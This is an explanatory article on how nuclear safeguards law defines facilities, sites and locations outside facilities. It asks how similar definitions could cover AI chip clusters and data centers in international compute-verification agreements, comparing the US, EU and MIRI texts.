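# Site, facility and location definitions in nuclear safeguards, and whether they can be used for AI compute

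## Why do inspection agreements need to define places, and what would they have to define for AI?

Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They depend on legal definitions of places. States declare "facilities" and the material in them, inspectors visit those facilities, and since 1997 a growing number of states have also had to describe the buildings on the "site" around each one. Inspectors have no right to go wherever they like in a country. A state must declare whatever meets one of the definitions, and inspectors may enter and count it, but they have little access to anything else.

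Inspectors' access to a building can depend on which side of a site boundary it stands. Suppose inspectors at a declared reactor want to see inside a nearby workshop. According to the US Department of Energy's 2020 summary of the rules, they can ask to enter on two hours' notice if the workshop is on the reactor's site. If it is across the road, outside the site, they must give at least 24 hours' notice and have a question or inconsistency to resolve. That could leave enough time to move equipment or material far away by lorry.

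Some researchers want states to be able to make and check agreements about artificial intelligence. Training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and any agreement to limit or monitor that training would need people or instruments where the chips are. The agreement would therefore have to define those places. Nuclear inspectors have worked with such definitions since 1962, so nuclear law is the obvious place to look for a model, though chips and computations differ from uranium in important ways.

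### The agency, the treaty and the two agreements

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that had 181 member states in December 2025, according to a fact sheet on ABC 17 News. Its Statute, in force since 1957, gives it the job of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The Statute also allows it to apply safeguards where a state asks for them. An inspector's powers therefore come from the agreement each state signs, and a state can sign one without being a member. Safeguards were in place in 192 states by July 2026, according to the article *Viewpoint* by Madden (2026), one of the agency's safeguards evaluators. The work is very physical. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according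 to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Most of those agreements exist because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, was extended indefinitely in 1995 and has around 190 parties. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III also requires these parties to accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material (broadly uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all their peaceful nuclear activities, according to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022).

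The comprehensive safeguards agreement turns that promise into procedures. Each state concludes its own, based on a model that the IAEA published in 1972 as information circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). The state gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and facilities, with design information for each facility, and the agency checks the list. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, the great majority of them comprehensive. An older type, based on INFCIRC/66, applied to particular facilities. The comprehensive agreement formally covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, including material that the state has failed to declare. However, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a memorandum from the US Congressional Research Service, points out that in practice the agency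 can inspect only the facilities and activities that the government has declared under this agreement.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive covert weapons programme in Iraq that years of annual visits to the country's declared facilities had almost entirely missed. The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which states may add to their safeguards agreements. A state that does so also tells the agency about its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, its uranium mines, its manufacture and export of certain equipment, its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years, and the use and contents of each building on the site of a facility. Inspectors also get access to more places, at shorter notice. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's Board of Governors in June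 2026, gives figures for 2025 that add up to 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought the total to 140 in 2026.

Only these legal texts contain binding definitions. The IAEA states in the foreword to its glossary that the glossary has no legal status and should not be used to settle disputes over the meaning of terms. Whether a given building belongs to a facility depends on what the state and the agency have agreed.

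### Is the declared material there, and is anything undeclared?

Safeguards are used to check whether the nuclear material a state declared is still where it should be and in peaceful use, and whether the state has nuclear material or activities that it never declared. Specialists call the first the correctness of the declaration and the second its completeness.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful nuclear activities" in 74 states, and no indication of undeclared production or processing. The agency calls this finding the broader conclusion, and only a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force can receive it. For 2025, 75 states received it. For the other 63 states with both agreements, the agency was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.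 The IAEA drew no conclusion for 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024, because they still had an old version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks for countries with little or no nuclear material.

Two current cases show how much verifying declared material depends on access to particular places. Iran had declared its highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not verify it and drew no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities. Ukraine has cooperated throughout, but the agency again withheld the broader conclusion because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevent inspectors from verifying some of its declared material where it is located. In both countries, the inspectors know what material they are looking for and what the state last reported about it.

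Undeclared material may be in a place that isn't on any list, so inspectors need clues, such as satellite images, trade records or traces of uranium on a surface, and the right to follow them to new places. This requires rules that cover the surroundings of known places and places that nobody has mentioned. To check declared material, inspectors instead need a place with a clear boundary, so that they can count what is inside and what crosses it.

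An agreement on AI would raise the same two questions about chips. Are the declared chips where the state said they were, and are they being used as it said? Are there undeclared chips? The question of use matters more for chips than for uranium, because a chip can run a forbidden job without being moved.

### From a chip to linked campuses

The basic unit of AI computing is a chip designed to do many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images. Nvidia is the leading maker, while Google and Amazon design their own chips. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them to a common measure, the H100-equivalent. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022. Nuclear law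 similarly weights uranium by enrichment, so that one number can describe a mixed stock.

A server is a single computer containing several chips, often eight. Servers are stacked in a rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fast cables join racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work together on one job. A cluster may fill part of a hall, a whole building or several buildings. A group of neighbouring buildings under one operator is a campus. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, occupies about 3.5 square kilometres. Operators can also link campuses in different cities to share a job, though the job then runs somewhat slower and less reliably.

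A cluster is therefore a network, while a campus is a piece of land, and organisations that count data centers have had to choose between them. Epoch AI chose land. Its database defines a data center as one or more buildings near each other that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialised for AI. It sets no hard limit on distance but uses a rule of thumb of less than 10 km, and it does not require a network between the buildings. This works very well for a public database. In a treaty, the rule of thumb would cause problems, because an operator could stay under a threshold by putting a second building 11 km away and running a cable to it.

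AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips process large amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, typically for weeks or months. Chips on the same training job must keep exchanging results, so training depends heavily on the network that connects them. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. A single request needs few chips, so an operator can spread this work over many buildings with little loss. Newer training methods also involve inference, because the model generates large numbers of answers and then learns from the better ones. The same hardware does both kinds of work, so an inspector cannot tell which is under way by looking at the racks.

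An inspector could also miss an entire training run during a short absence. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 500 trillion trillion operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. At that peak rate, 100,000 H100s would take about 58 days to finish the run. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's database, could finish it in about four. Real chips run well below their peak, so the true times are longer, but a run of that size could still begin and end between two monthly visits.

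### How much an outsider can see

The largest AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. Amazon runs the site for the AI company Anthropic. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and Abilene with 824. (Epoch AI's running database puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts, apparently because it is more recent.) For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Using this much power produces a lot of heat, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove it stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them.

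Finding a data center does not establish how many chips it holds. Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the difference could power hundreds of thousands of chips. Satellite images also do not show who is using the machines. Epoch AI says that outsiders often do not know this once a data center is running, and that operators can split one facility among many users and jobs.

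Epoch AI concentrates on data centers that will reach roughly 100 megawatts, and it warns that smaller ones are difficult to find and add up to a significant amount. In late 2025 the 13 large American sites it tracked held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of the 15 million or so that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, so most of the world's AI chips were somewhere else. This matters only if scattered chips can do what concentrated ones do. Epoch AI guessed in late 2025 that companies would mostly go on training each large model in a single data center for another two years, though it called this far from clear. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, deliberately assumes the worse case for inspectors, in which developers can train large models across many distant data centers with little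 loss of efficiency. If that is right, an agreement has to cover small data centers as well as giant ones. Drafting for the worse case seems safer, since a definition that covered only giant data centers would give developers a reason to spread their chips across smaller ones.

### Proposals, and no treaty yet

No agreement in force gives international inspectors the right to enter a data center and check what its AI chips are doing, so everything written about such inspections concerns agreements that states might make.

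AI agreements could be built around hardware, and so around places, because chips take up space and draw power, while a state can copy data and algorithms in moments without leaving a trace. Harack and colleagues make this argument, and propose special verification hardware inside data centers, together with a jointly checked data center that could examine sensitive computations without revealing them. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about data-center computations in 2025 but probably could after five years of serious effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty under which states would declare every "covered chip cluster", a set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, and submit it to monitoring. Other researchers have worked on compute accounting, in which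 inspectors check that a declared cluster's declared uses explain all the work it could have done.

The institute's threshold is very low, at sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. Colossus 2 has about 92,000 times as much computing capacity, so one definition would have to cover both a cupboard in a university department and a campus that uses more electricity than San Diego.

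## What counts as a nuclear facility, and what is a location outside facilities?

Nuclear safeguards cover places ranging from a university laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium to a plant that separates plutonium by the tonne. The 1972 model agreement divides these places into facilities and locations outside facilities, and it imposes much heavier duties on facilities. States must report the nuclear material in both, so the classification mostly affects how much inspectors learn about a place.

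### Seven plant types and a catch-all

Paragraph 106 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) defines a facility as either one of seven types of plant or any location where people customarily use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, whatever the location is for. The seven types are reactors, critical facilities, separate storage installations, and plants for conversion, isotope separation, fuel fabrication and reprocessing.

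Most of the facilities on the list handle uranium at successive stages of the fuel cycle. A conversion plant changes uranium's chemical form so that an isotope separation plant, usually called an enrichment plant, can raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel, a reactor uses the fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium and leftover uranium from the spent fuel. A critical facility is a research assembly that can sustain a chain reaction but normally has no special cooling. A separate storage installation holds material that another plant has produced or will use.

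A plant of one of the seven types is a facility even if it holds no nuclear material. Iran has declared 22 facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the agency's Director General. One of them is a research reactor at Khondab that was still under construction and held no nuclear material when attacks damaged it in June 2025. The plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium, is not a facility. Heavy water is not nuclear material, and heavy water plants are not among the seven types. The 22 also exclude the workshops where Iran makes and tests its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

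The Iranian list also shows that a facility is a plant, unlike a site, which is a piece of land. Bushehr has one nuclear power station but three facilities, one for each reactor unit. Isfahan has nine facilities, from a fuel factory to a tiny research reactor.

The catch-all covers places that do not fit the list. Tehran's Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratories, where Iran ran plutonium separation experiments in the 1990s, do not fit neatly into any of the seven listed types. They presumably count as a facility because of the amounts of nuclear material that scientists use there.

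### The effective kilogram

A kilogram of plutonium is far more dangerous than a kilogram of natural uranium, so a threshold in unweighted kilograms would make little sense. The effective kilogram adds a weighting to correct for this. For uranium, the weighting depends on enrichment, which is the share of the total weight made up by uranium-235 and the rarer uranium-233. Enrichment is about 0.7% in natural uranium, 3 to 5% in fuel for most power reactors, and about 90% in the uranium that weapons designers prefer.

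Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, with the enrichment written as a fraction. Flat multipliers apply to less enriched uranium and to thorium.

| Material | Multiplier | Amount equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 | 1 kg |
| Uranium at 93% | 0.93² = 0.8649 | about 1.16 kg |
| Uranium at 60% | 0.60² = 0.36 | about 2.8 kg |
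| Uranium at 20% | 0.20² = 0.04 | 25 kg |
| Uranium at 4% | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 0.0001 | 10 tonnes |
| Uranium at 0.5% or below, and thorium | 0.00005 | 20 tonnes |

Because the enrichment is squared, uranium at low enrichment counts for less than its uranium-235 content would suggest. The 625 kg of uranium at 4% contains 25 kg of uranium-235 and the 1.16 kg at 93% contains just over one kilogram, yet each comes to one effective kilogram. The uranium at 4% would still need a great deal of enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. A pure square rule would put the threshold for natural uranium at about 20 tonnes, and the flat multiplier halves that.

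Iran's stockpile shows how strong the effect is. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% and 2,391.1 kg enriched up to 2%, both as uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges. By the formula, the 60% stock comes to as much as 159 effective kilograms, while the 2% stock comes to less than one. A place that used only the 2% stock could therefore fall below the catch-all's threshold.

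The drafters chose a different formula in the same agreement for when a state asks to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards. Under that formula, 125 kg of uranium enriched to 4% counts as one kilogram, which is the exemption limit. The limit applies to the country as a whole, so a state cannot exempt more by spreading material over several laboratories.

### "Customarily", and the smaller places

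Paragraph 106 applies to places where people "customarily" use the material, and the agreement does not define the word. On its ordinary meaning, a laboratory that normally works with a few hundred grams of plutonium does not become a facility when a single shipment takes it over a kilogram for a week, and one that normally works with three kilograms is still a facility when its stock runs low. Places therefore don't change status with every delivery, and a laboratory gains nothing by running down its stock just before an inspection. However, somebody has to judge what is customary, and for a new laboratory the only evidence is what its owners say they plan to do.

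A location outside facilities, or LOF, is any other place where people customarily use nuclear material, in amounts of one effective kilogram or less. The term comes from the Additional Protocol. The 1972 text refers only to material "customarily used outside facilities", but it already has lighter rules for such places. Iran has declared one LOF, on the Tehran site of its atomic energy organisation, where it also has facilities.

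For an LOF, the state gives the agency a general description of how people use the material, its geographic location, the user's name and address, and an outline of how the user accounts for the material. The state does not have to describe the building's layout or equipment. The agency may make no more than one routine inspection a year if the contents and the annual throughput are each five effective kilograms or less, and it must normally give a week's notice.

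The five-kilogram limit also reduces inspections at small facilities. A reactor with very little fuel is still a facility, and the state must supply its full design information, but it can get at most one routine inspection a year. Above five effective kilograms, the ceiling is higher and depends on the type of plant and the amount of material. It is measured in inspector-days, each allowing one inspector up to eight hours' access on one day. Each reactor or sealed store adds 50 inspector-days to the country's annual total. A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, adds 30 times the square root of its effective kilograms, with a minimum of 450, so a plant with 400 effective kilograms adds 600. Any other plant adds 100 plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram, so a fuel factory that processes 625 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% in a year adds 500.

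These are upper limits, and the agreement also requires the agency to keep inspections to the minimum that works. The formulas are still a useful example of drafting, because they let the maximum inspection effort grow with the risk without changing the definition of a facility.

### Design information and the facility attachment

Once a plant counts as a facility, the state must give the agency what the agreement calls design information. This includes the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the general layout of the important equipment, the form and flow of the nuclear material, and the operator's procedures for measuring it. The state supplies the information on a standard form, the design information questionnaire, which the agency issues in different versions for different types of plant. The state must send an updated questionnaire before any modification that matters for safeguards.

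The text reflects states' worries in 1972 about industrial secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers part of the design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy, provided they can come back to it.

The agency first checks whether the questionnaire is complete. Inspectors may then visit the plant to compare the building with the documents, even when the plant contains no nuclear material.

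During the examination the agency also draws up an essential equipment list, which covers the equipment, systems and structures that the plant cannot operate without, such as the centrifuges in an enrichment plant. These items affect what the plant can do and how much material it can hold, so a change to one of them is a reason for the agency to review how it inspects the plant.

The results go into a facility attachment, a document specific to that plant. It is part of the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed working rules that each state negotiates with the agency alongside its safeguards agreement. The state and the agency can agree to change these rules without amending the treaty-level text. The attachment also limits inspectors' access on routine inspections to the "strategic points" specified in the arrangements, which are the places where measurements and cameras can together provide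 the information the agency needs.

### How long a facility lasts

The IAEA glossary divides the life of a facility into six phases: planned, under construction, in operation, shut-down, closed-down, and decommissioned for safeguards purposes. A location outside facilities (LOF) can pass through the same phases.

A shut-down plant is not operating but still contains nuclear material and could be restarted quickly. The shutdown may be for maintenance or permanent. A plant becomes closed-down when operations have stopped permanently and the operator has removed the nuclear material, including the waste. It still counts as a facility, because a plant with its equipment intact could resume work with undeclared material.

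The last phase begins only when the agency determines that operations have stopped permanently, the nuclear material is gone, and the operator has removed the essential structures and equipment or made them inoperable, so that nobody can use the place to store, handle or process nuclear material. The operator's announcement that a plant has closed is not enough. Inspectors can use the essential equipment list again here to see what to check.

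National law can follow the same scheme. In draft regulations, the UK government (2026) replaces "decommissioned" in its safeguards rules with "decommissioned for safeguards purposes". The draft also adds to the definition that operations must have stopped permanently and the nuclear material must be gone. The longer phrase helps because engineers use "decommissioned" for dismantling and clean-up, which can continue for decades after a plant can no longer handle nuclear material.

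### Reporting a plant before it exists

The 1972 agreement is vague about when a facility begins. The state must supply design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant, and the subsidiary arrangements set the actual deadline. Under Code 3.1 of those arrangements, the state originally had to report a new facility, in normal cases, no later than 180 days before the first nuclear material was due to arrive.

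A government could therefore build an enrichment plant and install its centrifuges without telling the agency or missing a deadline. Inspectors would learn of the plant about six months before it could start operating. If the government never admitted that it planned to bring in nuclear material, it could claim that the deadline had not yet arrived.

In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency's work between its annual conferences, approved a modified Code 3.1. Under it, a state must send early design information as soon as it decides to build a new facility or authorises someone else to build one, whichever comes first. It must then add detail as the project moves through design, construction and commissioning. States accepted the change one by one in exchanges of letters with the agency.

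Under the modified code, a facility legally exists once a state decides to build it. This makes a secret project much easier to recognise as a violation. If satellite images show a half-built, undeclared enrichment plant, the agency no longer has to show that anyone meant to bring in uranium soon. The Board applied the same idea to the small quantities protocol in 2005. A state with the old version can keep it until the state has nuclear material in a facility, but the revised version is unavailable to a state that has decided to build one.

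### Iran and the modified code

Iran stopped implementing the modified code on 23 February 2021, the same month it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. According to the Director General's report, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow the code. Iran has since published locations for new reactors and announced the start of work on power plants called Iran Hormoz. The agency has received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran has announced, and no plant called Hormoz is on the list of 22. Under the original 180-day rule, Iran would not have to report these reactors until shortly before their fuel arrived, which could be years away.

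The agency holds that Iran has no right to go back to the old rule, and the text of the 1972 model supports this. The subsidiary arrangements can change "by agreement between the Agency and the State", so neither side can undo a change alone. A state that reads the text differently can take the question to the Board or to an arbitral tribunal. On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution with the same title as the Director General's report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The Board stressed that Iran has a legal obligation to implement the modified code and cannot amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

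Iran's recent defence concerns safeguards as a whole. After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In February 2026 it wrote that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. This argument is partly persuasive for inspections of bombed plants, since the agency withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety. It is much weaker for the modified code, because Iran dropped the code more than four years before the attacks and a government can send design information without letting anyone in.

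An enrichment plant at Isfahan shows what can happen when inspectors lack design information for a declared facility. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, and the agency had to cancel its planned visit. When the agency asked again in early February 2026, Iran replied that the plant had been attacked. Later that month the agency offered to examine the design in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, instead of at the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. In November, almost a year and a half after the declaration, the agency wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm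 over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

Elsewhere, Iran has continued to supply design information. At the start of June 2026, inspectors visited Bushehr and examined recently updated questionnaires for all three reactor units.

### Function, quantity and habit

Paragraph 106 combines what a place is for, how much material people use there and whether they do so habitually. Each test would fail alone. With only a quantity threshold, a new enrichment plant would fall outside the rules until its first delivery of uranium, and a reprocessing plant would drop out whenever its operator emptied it. The list of plant types prevents both problems, but it can include only the types its drafters thought of, and an owner can call a plant something else. The catch-all then applies to what people actually do with the material, whatever the place is called, and "customarily" keeps a place's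 status from changing with the contents of its storeroom on a particular day.

Neither "location" nor "customarily" has a definition, and paragraph 106 contains no rule for adding up stocks that an owner has split. Suppose a company keeps 1.8 effective kilograms of material in two laboratories, half in each. If these count as two locations, neither is a facility. The drafters did include a rule against this kind of splitting for international shipments. A state must notify the agency of an export of more than one effective kilogram, and also of a series of smaller exports to the same country within three months that together exceed that amount.

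Paragraph 106 can be looser because splitting a stock gains the owner so little. The two laboratories would not have to submit floor plans, but the limit of one routine inspection a year would be the same as for a single facility with that much material. The state would still have to report all 1.8 effective kilograms, since the safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use apart from small exemptions. If the duty to report began only at the facility threshold, the same split would exempt the whole stock from reporting. An agreement with no reporting below its threshold would therefore need a much stricter rule than nuclear law has for adding up neighbouring or connected stocks.

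## Which groups of AI chips would count as a facility?

An agreement on AI would need a rule for adding up chips from the start, because operators divide, join and rent out groups of chips all the time. The United States and the European Union have already written such rules for domestic reporting and building permits, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote one for its draft treaty. None of the government rules lets foreign inspectors into a data center. The rules are still useful because each drafter had to decide how much computing power is enough to count, when two machines belong together, and whether it matters that they are in the same building, and the drafters' answers differ a great deal.

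### Speed and cables

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report it, including its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered machines that stood in the same data center, were "transitively connected" by network links faster than 100 Gbit/s, and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second when training AI.

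"Transitively" means that machines can be connected through other machines. If machine A has a fast cable to machine B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Without that word, an operator could argue that only machines with a direct cable between them count as one cluster.

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the threshold comes to about 101,000 H100s. The chip is twice as fast in a shorter 8-bit format, and half as many would reach the threshold. The order did not name a format, so a company with 60,000 H100s could have argued either way about whether it had to report. Manufacturers also advertise even higher speeds for some chips based on skipping multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity.

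The Commerce Department fixed part of this in September 2024, when it proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register (2024). It kept the 10²⁰ threshold, excluded sparsity from the count, and stated that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, though it still named no number format. It raised the minimum network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s, which would have left out clusters on older, slower networks. It also dropped the words about a single datacenter, so two buildings with a fast enough link between them would have counted as one cluster. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It had not made the rules final when President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

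### Buildings and megawatts

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which is in force, requires data center operators to send a yearly report to a European database if their computing equipment has a nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Its purpose is to rate the sustainability of data centers. The type of chip and the network do not matter, so a bank's ordinary servers count in the same way as a training cluster. Five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would be enough to pass the threshold.

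The regulation is much clearer about buildings than the American texts are. A data center may be "one structure or a group of structures", but the operator must report separately on each data center that has "a different physical location". Where several data centers share a campus, each operator reports on its own data centers. The regulation calls the campus a "facility", which is confusing for readers used to nuclear law, where a campus would be closer to a site.

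The Energy Efficiency Directive also determines who has to report when a company keeps its machines in somebody else's building, as many AI companies do. According to *The Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guest article published by the British technology trade body techUK, whoever owns or leases the building files the report, and a company that does neither only has to supply some of the data. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, since the building's owner, the chips' owner and the company training a model are often three different firms.

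A July 2025 White House order to speed up construction permits defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". This definition has the advantage of applying before any chips arrive. However, "dedicated to" makes a building's status depend on what the owner plans to do in it, so a developer could avoid inspection by planning a different use.

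### The covered chip cluster

MIRI's definition has by far the lowest threshold. Article II of its draft treaty, which is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with a capacity "greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Chips form a networked cluster if they are physically co-located, if the total bandwidth between the machines holding them exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory threshold, so a set of chips also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

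Co-location is therefore necessary for a cluster under the executive order, so machines in different data centers could never be one cluster, however fast the link between them. It is sufficient under MIRI's draft, where chips in the same place are always one cluster, even with no cable between them.

| Text | Capacity threshold | When machines count as connected | Does one building matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
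| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁰ operations per second, about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit format | Chain of links over 100 Gbit/s | Yes, the machines must be in a single data center |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024, never final) | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity | Chain of links over 300 Gbit/s | No |
| EU regulation (2024, in force) | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | No test | Each physical location reports separately |
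| US permitting order (2025) | More than 100 megawatts of new load for AI | No test | It must be "a facility", with no further test |
| MIRI draft treaty (proposal) | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Same place, or over 25 Gbit/s between machines, or working together | Enough by itself, but not necessary |

MIRI's examples of covered clusters include three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips and are not covered.

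MIRI's draft needs clearer wording. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" requires no connection between the chips, so 17 chips in 17 cities are a set. MIRI presumably does not mean this, since it would make the connection tests pointless. The draft also leaves out ownership. If ten companies rent space in a commercial data center and each keeps one eight-GPU server there, the building holds 80 H100s in one place. On a plain reading it contains a covered cluster, although no company can use another's machines. The draft would need to say who has to declare the cluster, as the EU rule does.

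A distributor's warehouse with 17 boxed H100s would also be covered. This seems to me the right drafting choice because someone could take the chips out and use them, which is also why nuclear law treats a separate storage installation as a facility. The American texts would not cover the warehouse, because boxed chips are not networked.

### Why sixteen?

The executive order's threshold is about 6,300 times MIRI's because the two texts have different purposes. American officials wanted to know who could train the largest models. A cluster at the order's threshold could, at its theoretical peak, perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, and companies had to report training runs of that size. MIRI wants to stop such training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs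 above 10²⁴ operations, with approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The notes to Article V on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explain how the cluster threshold fits these limits. According to the notes, 16 H100s using the 8-bit format at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Both figures are correct. At that speed, an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 perform 1.584 × 10¹⁶ and reach 10²² in about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or 731 days.

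The same arithmetic gives the times for larger clusters. The last column is MIRI's view of how hard they would be to find.

| H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Difficulty of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Likely challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Likely relatively easy |
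| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

Real training would lose some efficiency at the larger sizes, so the times at the bottom are too short, but the pattern would hold even if they were much longer. Clusters that are easy to find could break the 10²⁴ limit in about a day, and clusters that would need months or years to do so are hard to find.

The notes also justify the threshold of 16 by cost. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI chose 16 partly because lower thresholds would be increasingly hard to enforce. It treats its figures as best guesses and says the treaty's agency might have to lower this threshold to eight, the limit the book describes as clearly safe.

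A reporting threshold can be useful even if it covers groups of chips too small for inspectors to find reliably. Nuclear law similarly requires states to report material in small laboratories that no satellite could identify. If an undeclared holding later turns up through a sales record or an informant, its owner cannot claim that there was no duty to declare it.

### A list of types

Paragraph 106 of the 1972 nuclear agreement begins with a list of plant types, and any plant on the list counts as a facility even when it is empty. MIRI's definition has no such list, so a hall with 100 megawatts of power and cooling for AI racks is not a covered cluster until its seventeenth H100 arrives, when the operator may be days away from filling it.

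An AI agreement could close this gap with its own list of facilities. The obvious entry is a data center designed for AI above some power level, which the 2025 permitting order already has wording for. Another is a storage facility for AI chips. The state would then declare a large campus when it approved construction, as the modified Code 3.1 requires for nuclear plants, and inspectors would have the plans before the racks were installed.

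A list of facility types would be less useful for AI chips than it is in nuclear law, though. A reprocessing plant needs shielded cells and remote handling, and the building would make little sense for any other purpose. A data hall is a room with power and cooling, and cloud companies build halls for ordinary servers and later install AI racks in them, at least where the electricity supply allows it. MIRI's examples also include a misleading type, "every supercomputer". Some supercomputers, such as Japan's Fugaku, run on general-purpose processors and contain no GPUs.

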